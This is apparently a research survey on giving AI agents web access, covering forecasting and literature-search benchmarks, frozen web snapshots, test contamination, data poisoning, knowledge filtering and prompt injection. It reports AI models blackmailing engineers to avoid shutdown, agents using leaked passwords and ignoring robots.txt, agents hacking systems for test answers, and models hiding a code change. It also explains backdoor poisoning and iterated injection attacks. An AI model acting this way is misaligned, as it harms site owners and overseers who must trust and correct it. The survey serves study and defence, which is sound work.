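Logs of ordinary runs, in which the supporting documents were available, fit this explanation. More than half of the agents' queries were based on the model's guesses rather than on anything they had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models with reported figures used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

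A library of only wrong documents is an extreme case. A real snapshot would contain the right page for many questions, and the gains on those might outweigh the losses on the rest. Still, the result suggests that a partial copy of the web can be worse than none. A lab that gives an agent a year-old snapshot and then asks about this month's findings may get worse answers than if it had told the agent that it had no search.

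### Forecasts

The measured gains from retrieval are modest in forecasting, even though the task seems to depend on current information. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight models 287 yes-or-no questions about events that were still undecided on 1 July 2026. The models answered once without tools and once in each of three retrieval settings: a stored archive of news and Wikipedia pages, a live web search that withheld pages with later information, and both.

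The researchers scored each probability p against the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score (BS) is the average squared error, and the Brier Index (BI) converts it to a scale on which higher is better:

BS = average of (p − y)²

BI = 100 · (1 − √BS)

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. Retrieval improved all eight models in every setting, and the average gain with both sources was 3.4 points. For example, a rise from 54 to 57.4 means the Brier score falls from 0.212 to 0.181.

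Without retrieval, the best model scored 55.0 on the index, which means its squared error was about 19% lower than that of always answering 50%. With retrieval, the best result was about 31% lower than that baseline. Much of the remaining error probably comes from events that nobody could have predicted from the pages available on 1 July. On the 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket, every model trailed the market's forecast without retrieval, but the leading agents matched it with retrieval. Prediction markets are hard to match, so a few points on the index can matter in practice.

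Across the eight models, those that read more pages per question tended to gain more (rank correlation 0.83). Accuracy without tools had little relation to the gain. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. As in OWE-Bench, access has little effect on an agent that rarely uses it. A correlation across only eight models does not show that making a given model read more would improve its forecasts.

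Reading sources also did not prevent some mistakes. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than if they had always answered 50%, with or without retrieval. Wang and colleagues found agents that preferred an unofficial report to a newer official statement, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

The size of the benefit also depends on which search service an agent uses. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four commercial services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions and gave the stored results to different models. Switching the service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, which is more than the spread between the models and more than the fall of about 0.03 in the example above. Where models trailed the market most, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times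 as much of the gap to public information the agent missed as to information it misread. A test with one search service therefore measures the value of that service, and a better service might show a larger effect.

Forecasting tests have to withhold some live data to be informative. *Do Your Own Research (2026)* found that every model with access to market prices converged on the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it. A test that allows such access would mostly measure whether a model can copy a number, although that may be exactly what a user wants. Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites for this reason. Tests on past events also have to exclude pages that reveal the outcome. *ForeDreamer (2026)* also found better average forecasts with retrieved evidence than with no search across the models it covered, so more than one test supports the direction of the effect.

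### Scientific literature and research ideas

Retrieval can help an agent answer questions about scientific literature even without a web connection. In *SciLENS*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches a local index of about 12 million academic records and follows citations between papers. When they removed the retrieval and citation tools, performance fell sharply across their tests. They had built some of the test questions from chains of several papers, so a large drop was likely.

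The same study shows that access helps little if a model cannot use the tools properly. With every tool but no special training, the underlying model scored 14.4 out of 100 for correctness on SciFact, a test of scientific claims. After training on about 20,000 worked examples of tool use, it scored 85.9 with the same tools and index. Researchers who tested only the untrained model with and without search might have concluded that access to the literature hardly matters.

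Access to papers has a less clear effect on how AI systems invent new research. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared five systems that generate research ideas, running each with five language models. Each system started with five related papers. Four could also search a local copy of the Semantic Scholar database for other papers that existed at the time. The fifth used a single prompt and had no search. Together they produced 219,655 usable ideas in 12 fields.

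To measure how far an idea moved from its starting papers, Tang and Yang converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then calculated

distance = 1 − cos(idea, average of the five papers)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A distance of 0 means that they point in the same direction. The system without search stayed closest to its starting papers, at 0.265. The four with search ranged from 0.313 to 0.382, and later human papers that cited the starting papers averaged 0.410.

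Ideas that moved further were not better on the study's other measures. The system without search covered 33.1% of the following year's most common keywords in each field, compared with 23.4–32.8% for the systems with search. The human papers that its ideas resembled had about the same citation scores as those for the systems with search (0.423, compared with 0.411–0.427). This score is a weak predictor of impact, because its correlation with the actual citations of human papers was only 0.155.

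The comparison does not isolate the effect of search, because the four systems with search also criticise, plan, debate or rank ideas over several rounds, while the system without search makes one attempt. Agent Laboratory, the system that moved furthest, is explicitly prompted to produce ideas unlike any before, which could account for some of the distance. A cleaner experiment would turn search on and off within a single system. Tang and Yang's results suggest that literature search broadens an agent's starting point, but give no sign that it makes the resulting ideas more valuable.

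### When a website blocks the page

An agent with open web access still cannot read every page. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on requests that linked to a page the agent could not open. The obstacles included dead links, login screens, paywalls, CAPTCHAs, legal restrictions and server failures, and retrying never removed them. The test left out the largest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the strongest current agents might do better.

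The researchers built a simulated web with 225 requests, each in three versions. In the first, the page opened normally. In the second, the page was blocked, but a legitimate copy or another edition existed elsewhere, for example in a web archive, and the general search engine ranked misleading look-alikes above it. In the third, the page was blocked and had no legitimate alternative, so the agent succeeded only by declining to answer and giving the correct reason.

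The agents' average success rate fell from 89.4% when the page opened to 43.7% when it did not. When a legitimate alternative source existed, agents retrieved the information from it in 35.2% of cases. When none existed, they correctly reported the problem in 58.0% of cases. In the rest, they gave an unsupported answer, misdiagnosed the obstacle or broke an access rule. Some agents also wasted many steps on impossible requests. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged more than 37 steps on these, while a request with a working page typically took 3 to 5.

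The team also replayed 180 obstacles recorded from real websites. Average success was 63.4%, and agents found a legitimate alternative 70.1% of the time. These cases were probably easier because an ordinary search for a title sometimes led to another copy. The replay had no versions with a working page, so comparing its 63.4% with the simulated 89.4% means comparing different tasks.

Agents broke access rules in 11.0% of the simulated runs and 17.7% of the replayed ones. Violations included using leaked passwords, solving tests meant for humans, extracting paywalled text, disguising the agent's identity and ignoring robots.txt, the file that lists pages automated visitors should avoid. The rate on the replayed sites ranged from 6.9% for Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next to 42.1% for MiniMax-3.1-Flash. Liu and colleagues did not state the rules in the standard prompt because they expected agents to respect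 the websites' own signals.

Adding the access rules and a checklist for the final report to the prompt of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the only model tested this way, raised its success rate on blocked requests from 57.8% to 70.7% and reduced its violations from 11.0% to 8.3%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the checklist. Even with both, about one run in twelve had a violation, which is still a lot for an agent that makes thousands of requests.

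Blocked pages reduce the benefit of web access and give the agent an occasion to break rules. The overall effect depends on how often agents encounter them, which the study does not measure. If one task in ten involved a blocked page, average success in the simulated web would fall from 89.4% to about 85%. Operators can create similar obstacles, since a page missing from an allowlist looks to an agent much like a page that a website has blocked. An operator who restricts access would therefore do well to tell the agent which sources are off limits and when to stop looking.

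### Measured effects by task type

The effects in the table are in different units, so their sizes can be compared only within a row. Both ends of the range also partly reflect how researchers chose the tasks. Mercor kept engineering tasks that public work could not solve, and Fan and colleagues kept questions that only recent pages could answer. Ordinary work probably falls between the two. An operator deciding on web access would learn more from running a few dozen of its own tasks with and without it than from any one of these averages.

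| Task type | Comparison | Measured effect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long engineering tasks | Web snapshot or no search (Cole and colleagues) | +0.003 reward when offered; 0.000 when told to research | Public work could not solve the tasks; no downloads |
| Research ideas | Paper database or no search (Tang and Yang) | Further from starting papers; no clear gain in keyword coverage or likely citations | The systems differ in other ways |
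| Forecasts | Archive and filtered web or no tools (Wang and colleagues) | +3.4 Brier Index points on average | Gain varies with pages read; other tests show that the search service matters |
| Difficult academic questions | HLE with or without tools (R&D World) | +5.5 to +10.8 points | Tools can include code execution |
| Obscure older facts | BrowseComp with or without tools (Fan and colleagues) | +28.5 and +49.4 points for two models | Tools include Python; best of four attempts |
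| Obscure recent facts | LiveBrowseComp with or without search (Fan and colleagues) | From under 2% to 28.0–43.2% | Older pages could not answer the questions |
| Questions that span several papers | Local index or no retrieval (Zheng and colleagues) | Performance collapses without retrieval | Some tests specifically require retrieval |
| Questions whose supporting pages are missing | Search of a depleted library or no tools (Fan and colleagues) | From 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with search | The library contains only irrelevant pages and near misses |
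| Requests for a blocked page | Page opens or stays blocked (Liu and colleagues) | Success falls from 89.4% to 43.7% | Simulated web; the largest models are absent |

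## Experiments with frozen copies of the web in place of the live web

If an agent can do nearly as well with a stored copy of the web as with the live web, its operator gets much of the benefit of access at far less risk. Researchers have tried stored copies for training search agents, because live searches are slow and expensive, and for testing them, because live pages can contain the answers.

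### How the substitutes work

The usual substitute in training is a local library. Developers download a collection of pages, often all of Wikipedia, and a program called a retriever turns each text into a vector. It does the same with the agent's query and returns the texts whose vectors are closest. Some libraries are broader. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) used a GPT model to write likely queries, fetched pages for them in advance and added Wikipedia. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that was trained to search ClueWeb22, a large stored crawl of the web, and then tested with live search.

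A hosted snapshot comes from a search company that keeps dated copies of pages. For OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues used one from Exa. The agent sends a query and gets up to ten results with short extracts. It can then request a page, and the service returns text stored on or before 1 October 2026. If the service has no such text, it does not fetch the live page. The researchers set the cutoff date on every request without showing it to the agent, and they ran the search tools outside the sandbox, which had no network access. The queries still reach the search company, so a hosted snapshot is an outbound channel, but only to one known recipient.

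A replay store keeps the results of earlier searches. In *MTA-Agent* (2026), a program compares each new query with the saved ones and returns the result for the closest match if the cosine similarity is above 0.75. Otherwise the agent gets an error. A language model can also replace the search engine and write the results itself, as in *ZeroSearch* (2025).

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, went further and built a small fictional web:

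1. A program creates a network of invented people, cities and organisations, with links such as who was born where.
2. A language model writes a Wikipedia-style page for each of about 3,600 entries, and each page gets its own address.
3. For every link, the program tries 15 search queries. It keeps the link only if at least 5 of them find the page it leads to.
4. A language model turns chains of 1 to 12 links into questions, more than 41,000 in all.

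The agent can search for extracts and addresses or open a full page. Every question has an answer that the agent can find by searching but that no model could have learned in earlier training.

### Training search agents without live search

Reinforcement learning requires many searches because the model attempts each question several times. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one pass over 30,000 questions, with eight attempts each and three searches per attempt, needs 720,000 searches and costs over $500. A local copy avoids this cost and keeps a partly trained agent, whose behaviour nobody has checked yet, away from other people's websites.

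Wan, Wang and colleagues concluded in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2026, first released in October 2025) that live search during training matters a good deal. They tested eight agents with about 7 billion parameters each on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks. The three agents trained on static or simulated web data averaged 18.8, 40.8 and 50.9 out of 100, while the five trained on the live web averaged between 56.6 and 71.1. On GAIA, a benchmark of harder multi-step questions, the first group scored between 4.9 and 18.7 and the live-web group between 16.9 and 49.2.

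The comparison does not isolate the effect of live search, because six of the agents came from other groups, which used different questions, algorithms and amounts of training. Wan and colleagues raised their own agent's score from 61.4 to 71.1 by changing the reward, the algorithm, the data and the handling of errors, while using live search throughout. That gain of 9.7 points is larger than the 5.7-point gap between the best static agent and the weakest live one. ZeroSearch's score of 18.8 also looks odd. It is 32 points below that of the static agent Search-R1, whereas *ZeroSearch* reports a small lead over Search-R1 (40.9 to 39.5) on seven question sets. The tests differ, but a reversal of that size suggests that something in the set-up put ZeroSearch at a disadvantage.

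Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *ProMMSearchAgent*, training the same 7-billion-parameter model twice on questions about images. Text searches went to a local copy of Wikipedia in one run and to live Google in the other, and everything else was the same. Across five benchmarks, the Wikipedia-trained model averaged 48.8% and the Google-trained model averaged 1.9 points more. Tool calls took 457 seconds with the local copy and 6,018 seconds with live search. They apparently did only one short run of each kind, so chance could account for part of the 1.9 points. Both runs also used stored Google results for image searches, so the local version contained a little of the live web.

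Yan and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a trained agent loses when it searches a copy instead of the live web. They took 246 questions on which the agent had searched and ran the same queries against each source. Accuracy was 64.1% with live Google and 56.1% with the local Wikipedia. The samples differ, but this loss of 8 percentage points is much larger than the loss from training on the copy. This makes sense because an agent can learn to write good queries with any decent collection of documents, but can only find answers that the collection contains.

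The loss may be small if the frozen copy suits the questions. In *Search-E1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained and tested with a copy of Wikipedia got 38.2% of answers exactly right on four sets of multi-step questions, compared with 38.9% when trained and tested with Google. Researchers generally write such question sets from Wikipedia articles, so the copy had most of what the model needed.

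A poor library can also harm training. According to *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), the standard Wikipedia copy had no retrievable evidence for 3,321 of 9,000 training questions (37%). A model sometimes guesses the answer to such a question correctly, and the training then rewards a search that failed. Repairing the library affected scores more than the choice of training algorithm did. The static agents in the October 2025 study may therefore have performed worse partly because of gaps that developers can fill without giving the agents live web access.

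Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, appear to contradict that study. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent entirely offline and found that it kept up with larger agents that had trained online. Their method had three stages:

1. A program collected names and pages from the live web, and a language model wrote 66,000 difficult questions from them.
2. Stronger models answered questions on the live internet. The team kept 33,000 good records of their searches and reasoning, and trained the small model to reproduce them.
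3. The small model made several attempts at each task, and another model scored them. The team paired good attempts with bad ones, 21,000 pairs in all, and trained the small model to prefer the good ones.

The last stage used direct preference optimisation, which minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(T⁺) − Δ(T⁻)]), with Δ(T) = log π(T) − log π_ref(T)

Here T⁺ is the better attempt and T⁻ is the worse one. π(T) is the probability that the model being trained produces attempt T, and π_ref(T) is the same probability for the model before this stage. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. Everything in the formula can be calculated from stored text, so the model runs no searches while its weights change.

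| Agent | Parameters | Training | GAIA | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker | 8 billion | Offline | 51.5 | 12.8 | 26.6 | 49.0 |
| WebExplorer | 8 billion | Offline, then online | 47.6 | 14.6 | 31.8 | 53.0 |
| WebSailor | 32 billion | Offline, then online | 53.2 | 10.5 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| WebSailor | 72 billion | Offline, then online | 55.4 | 12.0 | 30.1 | 55.0 |

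OffSeeker roughly matches the 32-billion-parameter WebSailor, but WebExplorer, which is the same size as OffSeeker, outscores OffSeeker on three of the four benchmarks. In the figures that Zhou and colleagues collected, reinforcement learning after offline training raised a newer WebSailor's BrowseComp score from 24.4 to 35.3, but raised that of another agent, DeepDive, only from 5.6 to 6.3. OffSeeker's results are therefore good evidence that offline training can produce a capable agent, but they do little to show that online training would add nothing.

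The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because "training without the live web" means something different in each. The static agents in the October 2025 study practised on old or artificial pages. OffSeeker learned from recordings of agents using the live internet, and it had live search during its tests. Both results would make sense if realistic training material matters more than a live connection during the weight updates.

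SearchGym is harder to explain that way, because its agent trained only on invented pages. Tested with live search, the agent scored 42.7% on GAIA, compared with 38.8% for ASearcher, which was trained on the live web from the same base model. On XBench-DeepSearch the scores were 49% and 32%. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The lead on GAIA was only four questions out of 103.

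The order of the training tasks mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues mixed easy and hard questions instead of starting with the easy ones, their agent's GAIA score fell to 34.0%, below ASearcher's. A version of ASearcher trained on a local copy did worse than the live version on GAIA (26.2%) but better on XBench-DeepSearch (43%), so which kind of training was better depended on the benchmark.

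Invented pages may be useful because a model cannot answer questions about them from memory and has to search. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that agents often finish ordinary BrowseComp questions after one or two searches that confirm a guess. This largely stops on questions about recent facts, where agents search for longer.

### Finding the answers during a test

A test doesn't measure reasoning well if the agent can look up the answers. People post test questions on study sites, forums and code-hosting sites, and an agent with live search may come across them, which is called search-time contamination. An ordinary search is often enough to find answers, though a few agents broke into systems in 2026 to get them.

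Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels.

| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | Search results whose addresses point to the benchmark or to sites that commonly host tests | Matching addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question-context leakage | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer | Longest run of text shared with the question, divided by the question's length |
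| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and its answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the retrieved text |

On one benchmark, people checked the answer-leak detector by hand. Every leak it flagged was real, and it found 83.3% of all leaks.

The researchers ran an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical and biological questions. It retrieved a leaked answer for about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a recent benchmark, and 24% of those in MedMCQA, an older one made from Indian medical entrance exams. On MedQA, another exam benchmark, the agent had the right answer in 8% of cases when it retrieved a leaked answer and in 90% one turn later. Part of this increase comes from the scoring, which counted a turn without an answer as wrong.

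Weaker leaks had no consistent effect on scores. Agents scored higher on questions with metadata leakage than on other questions in four benchmarks, and lower in two. A visit to a site that hosts test data is therefore poor evidence that an agent cheated or benefited.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions with no detected leakage, 20.8%. But the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three questions. Even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong, those leaks added only 2 points. The rest of the difference may be only because the questions with metadata leakage were easier.

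On MedMCQA, web search raised the score from 72.5% to 87.3%. Excluding every question with a detected answer leak lowered the score with search only to about 85%, so most of the gain seems genuine.

Frequent leaks do not always inflate scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so it had almost no room to improve. The same leakage rate could inflate the score far more on a test that the model usually fails.

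A snapshot from before a test's release cannot contain a copy of the test. Cole and colleagues found that agents' searches for solutions to OWE-Bench returned nothing, and they require anyone who runs the benchmark with search to use a snapshot older than its tasks. A snapshot can still contain the material the questions came from. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

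### Keeping later information out

Tests of forecasting on past events have a related problem, because a search engine's date filter does not reliably keep out information from after the cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked Google's filter on 393 questions whose outcomes were known. They fetched about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade each page for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

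Leaks occur because the filter relies on a page's date, but the page's content can change after that date. One missile database, first published in 2017, passed a filter with a November 2021 cutoff even though its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. An old article can have a sidebar with new headlines, and some pages show the wrong date. A page can also leak information by omission, as when a timeline of US-Iranian conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war let the model infer that none had occurred by 2024.

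El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose questions with at least one page that revealed the answer. Developers can add further checks to live search. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a date filter, date limits on other tools, a block on sites that publish outcomes, and a language model that looks for leaks.

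A snapshot stores the old text itself, so later edits should not appear. Cole and colleagues report that, in one test, the service they used for OWE-Bench returned none of 1,100 objects created after the cutoff dates. By the 3/n rule of thumb, fewer than 0.3% of such objects would get through. In an audit of content, 3 of 300 search sessions for research papers and 1 of 300 for code libraries returned text that was too new or impossible to date.

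Another check used 150 settled Polymarket questions. A model that forecast from snapshot results did as well as the market price at each question's cutoff. When pages were filtered only by publication date, the model beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score. Such a large lead is suspicious and probably came from later information in the pages. The tie is weaker evidence that the snapshot had no leaks, because a model somewhat worse than the market could also match it with a little later information.

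The order of search results can reveal later events even when every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" restricted to articles from before 2020. Pages about the US Capitol ranked high, although the riot there took place in 2021. A modern search engine has presumably learned to connect the date with the Capitol from later text and users.

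OWE-Bench's snapshot has a mild form of this bias. In a test with matched pairs, it slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search does. This helps a researcher who wants a good software library, but it reveals part of the answer in a test of whether an agent can recognise a promising paper before others do.

No search tool can remove later knowledge from the model itself. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes a model making a forecast as of one date after being trained on data that run to a later date. Training text from between the two dates can reveal the outcome, even if the exact question never appears in it. A fair test on past events therefore needs a web snapshot and a model knowledge cutoff that both precede the events.

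### What a copy cannot supply

A snapshot contains no facts from after its date. On LiveBrowseComp, agents using a snapshot older than the facts in the questions would probably score about as low as they did without search, which was under 2%. Frequent updates limit how out of date the snapshot gets, but each one also adds new pages that nobody has checked and makes results harder to compare with earlier ones.

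A frozen copy of the web cannot supply information that depends on the moment of the request, such as a sensor reading, the current price of a share or the state of a server. It also cannot run a protein search, because the search service calculates its result from the sequence that the agent submits. A local installation of the program can do the same calculation on a stored database. A replay store might return the result for a similar sequence, which could be worse than an error because the agent would have no reason to doubt it.

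An agent working with a copy also cannot affect the outside world. It can practise filling in a deposition form on an imitation of the Protein Data Bank, where a mistake harms nobody. To deposit a structure, it needs a connection to the real archive and permission to write to it.

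## Experiments on harmful web content, in training data and in pages read later

An operator can inspect a snapshot before an agent searches it, but this helps only if a person or a program can recognise the harmful pages. Developers have the same problem when they collect web text for training. Researchers have measured how few planted documents can change a model, whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and how often agents obey hostile text they read during a task.

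### Planted documents in training data

Anyone who can publish or edit web pages has some chance of influencing the models that later train on them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to ensure that planted examples enter a dataset. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages later. An attacker who takes over an address before the download can put different content there. Other datasets use regular snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. If an attacker edits a page just before the snapshot, the moderators' correction comes too late.

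Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular datasets and knew of no real attack on such a dataset. They proposed checking that downloaded files match the originals. For snapshots, they suggested copying pages in random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to undo bad edits.

In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training data. They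 also varied the amount of clean text and used three random seeds per configuration, training 72 models in total.

Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400–900 random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise, which security researchers call a backdoor. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity:

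perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability of each token given the text before it. Predictable text has a low perplexity and random text a high one.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training tokens.

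The pattern also held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. They then planted examples in the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller dataset, so that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

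These results do not show that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial model. Reflection trained Beam on about 90 times as many tokens as were used for the largest model in the experiment. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, whereas an attacker's pages would have to get past the developer's filters. A quality filter could easily catch pages of random tokens. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers apply before release, and earlier research on that question is inconclusive. An attacker might also need more documents to train in a more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action that an agent takes only in one situation.

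A backdoor has no effect until the model encounters its trigger. If the model can read only local files, the trigger has to be in those files or in the user's request. An agent that reads the live web could encounter it on any page, so whoever planted the poisoned documents could also choose when to set off the behaviour. Web access could therefore make a poisoned model more dangerous, although Souly and colleagues did not test this.

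### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Developers can also remove documents from the training data so that a model never learns something dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* for models whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model to undo its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the knowledge was never in the weights, a little retraining should not bring it back.

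Their filter works in three steps:

1. A program compares each document with a list of terms that a language model drew from texts on dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the dataset, which settles about 92% of cases.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain knowledge related to biological threats.
3. The program drops documents that score above a threshold.

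A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document the word list catches, which is 8.4% of those in the main stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to dangerous work. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance.

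The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps had usually been enough to undo earlier safeguards. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics.

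O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability on tests of other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. But the models were small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one answered about half of the public WMDP-Bio questions correctly. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related facts that the filter left in.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in their context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

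A filtered model with web search may therefore regain much of what the filter removed, if the information is online and the agent can find it. The experiment probably overstates how easily this would happen, because each abstract contained the answer and the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could answer with it. An agent would have to find the right paper, and possibly combine several, with little background knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can search for the information gains less from having a model do it.

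How much the filter protects therefore depends on the agent's level of access. An operator could run the same filter over a snapshot before letting the agent search it. With the live web, the filter would have to check each page as it arrives, and an agent with an unrestricted connection might get around it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this weakness to give trusted users more capability. A provider would give their models a database of the missing knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. Anthropic has studied a related approach in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), where such knowledge is kept in separate parts of the model that the developer can switch on or off.

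### Behaviour learned from stories about AI

Training text can also cause harmful behaviour when nobody planted it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that, in fictional test scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, with Claude Opus 4 doing so up to 96% of the time. The company considered two main explanations, that its later training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or that the behaviour might have come from the original training text and not been removed by later training. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

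The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), gives two main pieces of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that the model was continuing a story the way stories about AI usually go. The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories in which an AI behaves well. Harmful behaviour in the tests fell significantly, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which added documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

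This makes it plausible that web text influenced the behaviour, but good stories could help even if bad ones did not cause the problem. A more direct test, following O'Brien and colleagues, would train one model with the stories about evil AI and one without. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. They also reduced harmful behaviour across three scenarios from 22% to about 1% by a different method, training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma. Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and filling that gap may matter more than where the behaviour came from.

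According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in this test. Haiku 4.5 had trained on very similar scenarios, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5, which had also trained on them, came close to zero but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. In later simulations by Anthropic, frontier models altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

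Adding text was less successful in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology texts they filled with errors, hoping to make the dangerous knowledge harder to recover. This worked no better than filtering alone, and sometimes raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics. Perhaps it is easier to change how a model expects an AI to behave than to replace a body of facts with consistent false ones.

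### How often prompt injection works

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to summarise a web page about growing protein crystals. The page's owner has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to end their summaries with a pancake recipe. The researcher cannot see the instruction, but the agent receives it with the rest of the page. If the agent adds the recipe, the prompt injection has worked. Such attacks are possible because the model receives the user's request and the page as one sequence of text and has to distinguish the user's instructions from the rest.

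Measured attack success rates range from 0% to over 95%. Much of the difference comes from how many attempts an attacker gets and whether the attacker can revise the text after a failure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both factors in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected more than 32,000 injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They placed the injections in rewritten copies of the pages, with private details removed, and gave seven agents 1,024 tasks.

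For each task, the attack began with the original injection. If it failed, one language model analysed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, with a limit of 64 attempts. An attack succeeded only if it achieved a goal the researchers had set beforehand.

| Agent | Original injection | Up to 64 attempts | Goal: change the answer (up to 64) | Goal: change files, messages or other data (up to 64) |
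|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
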